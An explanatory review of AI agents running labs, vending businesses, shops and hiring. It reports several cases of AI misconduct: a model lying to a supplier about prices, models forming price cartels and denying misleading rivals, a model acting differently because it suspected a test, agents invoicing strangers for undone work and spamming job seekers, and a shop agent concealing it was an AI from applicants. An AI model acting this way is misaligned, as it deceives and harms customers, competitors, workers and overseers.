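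The A-Lab paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that none was new. They examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had counted as full successes, two of them made with human help, and found problems with 35. For 18, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly. For 24, they found no evidence that the metals were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed. Five of the compounds were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

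Later work supports the objection about novelty. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, found known disordered versions of 22 of 35 claimed successes, although they relied partly on Leeman and colleagues' identifications. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* searched a database of known crystals and found geometrically close matches to all 43 of the A-Lab's full and partial successes. This is weaker evidence because a close match can contain different elements. MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, had a similar problem. The material chemists made to test one of its predictions belonged to a known disordered family, according to a reanalysis cited in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026).

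In an *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues said they had meant that the compounds were new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They re-examined the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data. The corrected paper reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, but these are not the same 36 as in Leeman and colleagues' analysis.

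The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of a target, while their critics say it is an already known material. Elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, are also hard to tell apart with X-rays, so in some cases the data can't show whether the metals are ordered. This matters for the A-Lab's feedback because the software stopped working on a target once it measured a yield above 50%, which was too early if the measurement was wrong.

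In the corrected results, recipes based on published chemistry produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and recipes from an algorithm that learned from the A-Lab's failures produced the other six. The algorithm could not have a sample reground and heated again at a higher temperature. When people did this with some of the failed samples, they obtained two more targets.

### How GPT-5 ran experiments

Ginkgo and OpenAI worked on cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. A mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, *lysate* (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and other ingredients, such as salts and sources of energy. GPT-5's objective was to minimise the cost of the ingredients per gram of a green fluorescent protein, which robots can measure by its glow:

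cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein from a litre

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells, each holding 20 microlitres. GPT-5 normally specified 78 mixtures per plate, with four copies of each to reduce random error. Software then checked the design for correct volumes, available ingredients and the required controls. Because some designs failed, the researchers requested twice as many as they needed.

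Ginkgo's software turned the approved designs into instructions for the robots. The robots filled the wells, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the protein. The results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. People prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the programs that controlled them.

The checks showed that the robots could carry out a design but did not test whether the design was good. Two of 480 plates had basic flaws that the researchers discovered only afterwards. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and the wells contained only glucose and ribose besides the ingredients common to every well. Those wells produced no protein. A plate designed to make protein as expensively as possible could also have passed the checks, but it would have wasted only laboratory time and ingredients.

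In the first three rounds, another language model played the part of a senior scientist and scored the designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores. In the next two rounds, the researchers chose at random among the designs that had passed the checks, and costs still fell. The study did not find clear evidence that the scores were useful, though they may have been.

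GPT-5 could not buy anything. It suggested so many extra ingredients in its notes that the researchers asked it to rank them. They then bought the ones they could find, but most of the enzymes it had suggested were not for sale.

### What changed from round to round

| Round | Mixtures | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | No earlier results available | Starting point |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
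| 2 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 3,211 | New DNA, better lysate, fuller data, software tools and literature | Large improvement in cost and yield |
| 4 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 3 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 7,809 | Designs scored against experts' criteria | Similar cost, higher yield |

The costs in the table are per litre of mixture. The cost per gram fell in every round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the six rounds. Smith and colleagues give those figures for the whole six-month project and attribute only 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the rounds. Their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures.

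Rounds 0 and 1 come closest to comparing the same model with and without laboratory results. GPT-5 designed round 0 using only what it had learned in training, and round 1 using measurements as well. Round 0 tested more than four times as many mixtures, which gave it more chances to produce a cheap one by luck, yet round 1 produced cheaper ones. This suggests that the measurements helped. But the researchers had also changed some of the stock solutions to make the robots' work more precise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the measurements.

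The improvement in round 3 is even harder to attribute. The researchers had switched to different DNA and improved how they made the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and more detailed records of the experiments, including errors by the robots. The papers it received included a 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues that described the cheapest recipe known at the time. GPT-5 had already suggested several of that recipe's important ingredients, so it did not get all its ideas from the preprint. A controlled test would change one of these things at a time, for example by giving GPT-5 the preprint and tools but withholding the laboratory results.

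### From $698 to $422 a gram

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for Olsen and colleagues' recipe. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39, and cost roughly $1,280 per litre, compared with $1,676. The higher yield and the lower cost per litre therefore contributed about equally to the saving.

An estimated $325 of the $390 saved on each litre came from using less lysate and DNA, in amounts fixed by the laboratory's procedure rather than by GPT-5. Olsen and colleagues' recipe, in which these two ingredients account for more than 90% of the cost, contains 30% lysate by volume and 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre. Ginkgo's robots used 25% lysate and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre in every well. The reported cost of the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, so they account for only about $65 of the saving per litre. GPT-5's contribution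 was to find mixtures that produced a lot of protein with the fixed amounts of lysate and DNA.

Even the higher yield may not be entirely due to the mixture. Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 from Olsen and colleagues' published results, which came from different lysate in a different laboratory. Testing both recipes side by side with the same lysate and DNA would show how much GPT-5's mixture adds. The result would look far more impressive against one commercial kit, which costs the equivalent of $800,000 per gram at list price, although Smith and colleagues say such prices are not directly comparable.

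The $422 also comes from tests that people carried out by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in the robots' 384-well plates. In the plates, the same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for Olsen and colleagues' recipe. Of the six finalists, it had the lowest yield in plates and tied for the highest in tubes, so measurements in one container can be a poor guide to results in another. If the researchers had picked the finalist with the highest yield in plates, they would have chosen one that cost $466 a gram in tubes.

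Measurements also contain random errors, so picking the best of many measured results can produce an overestimate. Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by retesting the most promising mixtures. The six finalists cost between $422 and $470 a gram in tubes, at least about a third less than the baseline. Their measured yields varied by roughly 6 to 10% between copies of the same mixture, so their order is uncertain.

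OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the finalist mixtures on twelve other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The other three may need a different mixture.

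## Vending machines run by language models, simulated and real

GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots but could not buy ingredients. Other language models have had a small budget to run a vending business, in which they have to buy stock, set prices and make a profit. The business is either a simulation, in which software simulates the suppliers and customers, or a real shop in an office.

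### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first simulation. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It can search the web, write emails, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. For physical work, such as filling the machine or collecting cash, it instructs a second program that stands in for a human helper.

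The agent looks up real wholesalers and writes to them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, writes each wholesaler's reply using public information about the company. If the agent places a proper order, the goods arrive a few days later.

A formula stands in for the customers. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price p₀, a normal number of daily sales, and an elasticity ε, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If the agent charges p, a day's sales are roughly

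normal sales × [1 + ε × (p − p₀) / p₀] × adjustments

where the adjustments cover the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. The simulation then adds some random noise and caps sales at the stock in the machine.

Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and a price elasticity of −1.5. An agent that buys cans at $1.50 and sells them at $2 makes $5 a day. Raising the price to $2.40 reduces sales to seven cans but increases the profit to $6.30. If the agent instead finds a supplier who charges $1 and keeps selling at $2, it makes $10 a day, which is more than it could make at any selling price with the $1.50 supplier.

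Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it acted as if an order had arrived early, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, Sonnet tried to contact the FBI.

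### A year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average balance, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Grok 4.3, an earlier xAI model, had finished with $35. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, about four times Astra's result.

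The balances leave out the cost of running the models. Running Astra for a year costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, more than the $730 the agent pays for its vending machine, while running Sol for a year costs $104. Subtracting these fees and the $500 starting money leaves about $14,200 for Astra and $13,800 for Sol, so most of Astra's lead disappears.

*Vending-Bench 2* reports that the best models work steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. Some of the bargaining is dishonest. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda, then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs found that Astra achieved a high score without ever lying.

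*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. The agents' written reasoning can help explain this. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was in a test, and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. The suspicion may not have caused the small orders, but a model that recognises a simulation may act differently in a real shop.

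### Agents that agree on prices

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade, but each gets its own score. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

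Such agreements are hard to keep. Suppose two machines sell water that costs them $1 a bottle. If both charge $3, each sells 20 bottles a day and makes $40. If one cuts its price to $2.80 and sells 30 bottles, it makes $54, while the other sells 10 and makes $20. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

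Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in none of its four. Opus 5.5 played against different models, which may have proposed cartels less often. But it also considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time, so the change was probably not due to its opponents alone. Andon Labs could read the agents' emails, whereas economists in the RealPage case had to infer coordination from rents and vacancies.

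### The shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius could search the web, choose what to stock, set prices at the checkout, keep notes, and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. People did all the physical work, with Andon Labs employees coming to the office to restock the shelves.

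The shop lost money. Anthropic charts the decline in the shop's worth but gives no total in the text. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs.

It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online in the United States for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where staff could get the same drink free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

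Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up almost all its customers. On a $3 drink that costs the shop $2, this discount removes three-quarters of the profit. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, which ended after Claudius attributed it to an April Fool's joke.

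Some of its work was competent. It quickly found suppliers for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, started a pre-order service at a customer's suggestion, and refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

### Phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which almost everything about the shop changed:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
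| Research | Web search | Better search and a web browser |
| Records | Notes | Customer database, reminders, and the purchase cost of each item in stock |
| Payment | On the iPad or by Venmo, a payment app | Also links for collecting money before ordering |
| Other AI agents | None | A chief executive and a merchandise designer |
| Sites | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York and London |

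The business improved until it rarely had a week with a loss, although it still could not reliably make a profit on some of its most popular items. Anthropic considers set procedures one of the most effective changes. Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

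The merchandise agent, Clothius, also helped by designing T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. Some tungsten cubes became profitable too, which was easier once Andon Labs bought a laser machine and could engrave them itself.

The chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times that many. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and gave the shortfall as $12,287.25, about $64 too little. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite Cash.

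People still delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic had withheld a payment tool so that it would check with a person before buying. People also had to step in when customers led the agents into mistakes. For example, during a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir himself had been elected. The project's overseers overruled it and gave the job to Cash, as they had already planned.

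### The newsroom trial

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had grown tired of tricking Claudius, so the company handed it over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the setups from both phases. Futurism reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anthropic says the reporters also found ways to get goods for free.

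The newsroom result makes the office profits harder to interpret. Anthropic says it helped that employees had stopped pressing Claudius for deals, while the reporters were new customers who wanted to see what they could get. Part of the improvement in phase two may have come from easier customers rather than from Claudius running the shop better.

### How the simulation differs from the shop

In the simulation, the agent bargains mostly with suppliers, to get lower prices. In the office, customers bargained with the agent and were much better at it than the agent was. Simulated customers follow a formula that makes them buy less when the price rises, but they can't claim that a colleague got a discount. Version 2 adds demands for refunds, which test a small part of the agent's ability to handle this kind of pressure. A model could do very well in the simulation and still let real customers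 talk it into giving away tungsten cubes.

The law came up in the shop only because a person mentioned it. An engineer asked to lock in a January price for a large amount of onions. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the price rose and the engineer would pay it if the price fell. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and Cash withdrew the offer. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ people. The published rules of Vending-Bench 2 include dishonest suppliers but no regulator, so an agent can fix prices there without risking a fine.

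Delivery was difficult in both versions. People caused many of the office shop's losses, but they also corrected mistakes that could have ended a simulated run. In the first simulation, Sonnet wrongly believed its stock had arrived, nobody corrected it, and the business collapsed. In the office, an Andon Labs employee could tell Claudius that a conversation it remembered had never happened.

Mistakes in the real shop cost a little real money. The simulation costs only the fees for running the model, so Andon Labs can repeat the simulated year several times and compare dozens of models under the same rules. Anthropic had only one business, and the setup kept changing, so it could not tell how much of the business's success was luck.

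### Authority or competence

In the simulation, a model's competence limits how well it does. Every model has the same $500, tools and authority to spend, yet average balances range from $35 to more than $15,000. A better model can therefore make a large difference without any change in tools.

Claudius had enough authority to lose money in phase one. Its prices and discount codes took effect without anyone's approval, and when it asked for metal cubes, people bought them on its behalf. If it had been able to pay suppliers directly, it could have bought the same cubes faster. In phase two, the shop did better although a person still had to approve purchases, which suggests that the lack of a payment tool had not limited its profits. Some of the changes reduced Claudius's freedom, since it had to follow procedures and refer financial decisions to Cash.

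Phase two does not show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools. Separating them would take at least four shops with similar customers, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools. If the old model did almost as well as the new one once it could see what each item had cost, better records would explain most of the gain. A test of the effect of authority would give both models the same tools but let only some shops pay for stock without approval.

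Anthropic suspects that many of the errors came from training the models to be helpful, which made Claudius act more like a friend than a merchant. Under the swap test, a Claudius instructed to please customers instead of making a profit might have given away many of the same discounts and cubes. Even when a system has authority, its objective can have little effect if the system doesn't pursue it consistently.

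A later experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave agents more freedom. Seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on real transactions, and running them cost about $2,800. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The strangers did not pay, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

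In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and run them in the real world. Fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Wider authority did not make these agents profitable, but their task was harder than Project Vend, where customers were already walking past the refrigerator, and new businesses often lose money at first. Andon Labs has also given agents authority over staff at a café in Stockholm and at a San Francisco shop with two employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the shop.

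## Hiring: AI interviewers and an AI shop manager

In Project Vend, Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Two other projects gave AI systems a part in hiring. A recruitment firm in the Philippines let an AI voice agent conduct job interviews but left every hiring decision to people. At a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants, chose the staff and later recommended dismissing one of them.

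### Interviews by a voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service workers for large American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

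The AI interviewer was a language model with software for understanding and producing speech. At the start of each call, it told the applicant that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and career goals, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

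PSG's recruiters were sceptical. Only 15% of those surveyed expected the AI interviews to lead to more offers, and 48% expected the people hired to be less likely to stay. The results were better than they predicted:

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
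| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI group did better even though about 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI and another 7% failed for technical reasons.

The last row of the table is the product of three shares:

still employed = offered a job × started, if offered × stayed a month, if started

Multiplying the rates of job offers, starts after an offer, and one-month retention gives 0.087 × 0.647 × 0.820 ≈ 0.046 for the human interviewers and 0.097 × 0.680 × 0.819 ≈ 0.054 for the AI. Most of the gain came from extra offers, and the rest from more people starting the job after an offer. About 82% of those who started in each group stayed for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted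 an offer, including those who never started.

If recruiters had lowered their standards after AI interviews, more of the new workers would probably have dropped out. The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also finds that the people hired were no less productive.

PSG could make more offers because its clients needed a steady supply of staff. The number of suitable applicants limited its hiring, so a process that identified more of them led to more hires. At a company with ten vacancies and fifty suitable applicants, the same interviews might change who got the jobs but could not increase the number of people hired.

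### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to "controlled variance", meaning the AI interviews were more consistent than the human ones but still adapted to each applicant. If one recruiter asks about gaps in employment and another doesn't, the difference between their interviews partly reflects the recruiters. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters. The AI interviews also had more back-and-forth, which predicted job offers in the interviews done by humans.

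Some evidence does not fit this explanation. After an AI interview, recruiters gave less weight to their interview scores and more to the language test. One would expect the opposite if the AI interviews were more informative, though recruiters may have distrusted interviews they had not conducted themselves.

Human recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. Applicants had to complete the interview before taking the test, so the AI may have increased offers partly by rejecting fewer people during the interview. It is unclear how much this contributed, since many of the people human recruiters turned away would presumably have failed later anyway.

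Besides changing the interviewer, the experiment changed whether recruiters had taken part in the interviews they judged. Recruiters in the human group had interviewed the applicants themselves, but those in the AI group had not. Having a second recruiter review the human interviews would show whether this difference affected the number of offers.

Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. However, the AI agent called anyone who did not choose in time, explained how it worked, and asked them to decide. Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a person.

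The AI could not offer anyone a job, but the information it gathered for recruiters affected who got one. If someone changed its instructions so that it asked only about experience and not shift work, recruiters would still make every decision, but they would have less evidence about which applicants were likely to leave. They could notice the missing topic and call the applicant, although that would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

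The experiment covered one recruitment firm and entry-level jobs. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the experiment does not show that AI can select staff by itself across occupations. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm and kept access to its data.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

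PSG's recruiters made the final decision, which is useful only if their judgement adds something. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test recommended applicants, but managers could hire someone else. An earlier draft estimates that testing made new workers stay in the job about 15% longer.

Managers who more often overruled the test made worse hires on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. A manager may know something useful that the test can't measure, such as how an applicant treated the receptionist, but she may also prefer people who resemble her.

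Suppose a shop has ten vacancies and the ten recommended applicants would stay for 200 days on average. If the manager replaces four of them with people who stay for 150 days, the average falls to 180. Raising the compliance rate would help this shop, but would hurt it if the manager's choices stayed for 250 days.

The firms did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test, so managers who often overruled it may have differed in other ways. For example, a manager of an unpopular branch might have had to make exceptions because the best applicants turned her down. The result is also an average, so some overrides may have been right.

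### An AI agent with a lease

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, gave an agent a much larger role at Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to SFist (2026), the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative.

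Luna uses the internet, email, a phone line and security cameras. To prepare the shop, it found painters on Yelp, hired a muralist, and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it also posted job advertisements on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience. It hired two full-time workers but forgot to schedule any staff for opening day.

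PSG's interviewer always disclosed that it was an AI, but Luna sometimes did not. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna left this out when it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring someone. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

The magazine Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. The report does not establish whether experience or duties explained the gap. Luna also changed the staff handbook after it saw an employee on camera looking at a phone during a quiet hour.

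Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. It ordered the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The human staff greet customers and restock the shelves. Andon Market's own post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name, says that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input, and that it asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Andon Labs' software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks a rule, so they can intervene.

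### What the shop has lost

NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which draws on a report in *Time*, says that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March 2026 to $61,186 five months later. The shop had made sales but no profit. The balance fell by about $7,800 a month, and at that rate the remaining money would last about eight more months, well short of the three-year lease.

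The shop's loss may be smaller than the fall in its bank balance, because some of the money went into stock it could still sell and furnishings it would use for years. The loss could also be larger, because Andon Labs may have paid some costs from another account. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the rent came out of Luna's $100,000, sales must have covered nearly all the other spending, including wages.

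Two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $6,900 a month, or roughly $35,000 over five months. If Andon Labs paid the rent and these wages separately, the project would have used up about $111,000, almost three times the fall in the balance. So the two accounts of the shop's finances could differ widely and both be correct.

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated incident-database entry, links the shop's losses to Luna's management decisions. But the balance fell over five months that also included spending to open and stock the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs. If so, part of its value to the company is publicity, which does not appear in the shop's accounts. Some sales may also have come from people curious about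 the AI.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona found suppliers, set the menu prices and applied for food permits, according to Business Today (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

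Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see.

The baristas could refuse to boil an egg in an oven, but Mona had already spent the money. Their knowledge of the kitchen would have been more useful before Mona placed the order. Asking them to approve unusual purchases would have reduced Mona's authority and probably saved money.

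By early May the café had sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Those figures cover only the first few weeks of trading, when the café still had start-up costs. Petersson, the co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Time* that physical labour will be the bottleneck for powerful AI systems, but more baristas would not have made the café's eggs usable.

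### Seventeen late arrivals

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to part ways with an employee of the San Francisco shop, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. According to the commentator Goryachev, the policy called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and further violations could lead to dismissal.

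The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift, which a full-time worker would reach in about two weeks. If those late arrivals counted as unexcused, the policy called for a warning long before anyone considered dismissal.

Luna had lost track of the policy. Accounts conflict on what it did instead. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it gave progressive warnings and arranged more training over several months. Goryachev writes that it let every late arrival pass without a warning, and the newsletter LobsterBlog says it answered "no worries" all 27 times staff were late. An employee given that answer could reasonably believe the manager had excused the delay.

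Andon Labs then intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for existing policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. LobsterBlog, citing *Time*, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a human manager asked a leading question. If that is right, Luna's first answer was closer to its own policy than the decision Andon Labs announced.

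Reports also differ on which model was used. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs' announcement, which NDTV quotes, names Claude Opus 4.8. The company's statement is the better evidence, and the shop has used more than one model.

Changing the model did not solve the problem. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". News Anyway takes this incident from the Andon Labs post *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire* and places it after the dismissal, which would put the dismissal some weeks before the August announcement.

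Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models and said that most would have made the same decision. This suggests that the recommendation did not depend much on which model made it. But the replay shows less if it began by giving the models the attendance record and asking whether the employee was a good fit, because they would not have had to notice the pattern themselves over several months. Replaying the events without the question, and again with a question that favoured keeping the employee, would show how much the wording mattered.

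### Legal employer and managing agent

Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. An employee with a claim over unpaid wages would therefore have to make it against Andon Labs rather than Luna. Goryachev describes Luna as having the authority to hire and fire, but the division of work was less simple:

| Decision | Who made or proposed it | What Andon Labs had to do |
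|---|---|---|
| Choosing stock and prices | Luna | Nothing, unless it wanted to intervene |
| Hiring | Luna | Employ the people Luna chose |
| Excusing a late arrival | Luna | Nothing, unless it wanted to intervene |
| Dismissal | Luna, after questions from Andon Labs | Review the recommendation and carry it out |

Luna had the authority to excuse an employee's lateness but could only recommend a dismissal. This arrangement favoured keeping staff, because the employee stayed if Luna forgot its policy and Andon Labs did nothing.

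This protected the staff from a hasty decision by Luna, but it also meant months of late arrivals at the shop. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. He presented the episode as evidence that an AI manager is not more ruthless than a person. One case can't establish that, especially since people chose when to raise the matter and had the final say.

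It is hard to tell how much Luna's recommendation mattered. Petersson said that Andon Labs would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that it saw no need because the dismissal was warranted. By that standard, Andon Labs might have accepted a decision to keep the employee, since tolerating lateness is neither illegal nor unethical. But if Andon Labs asked a leading question after Luna proposed a warning, it was steering the result before the formal review began.

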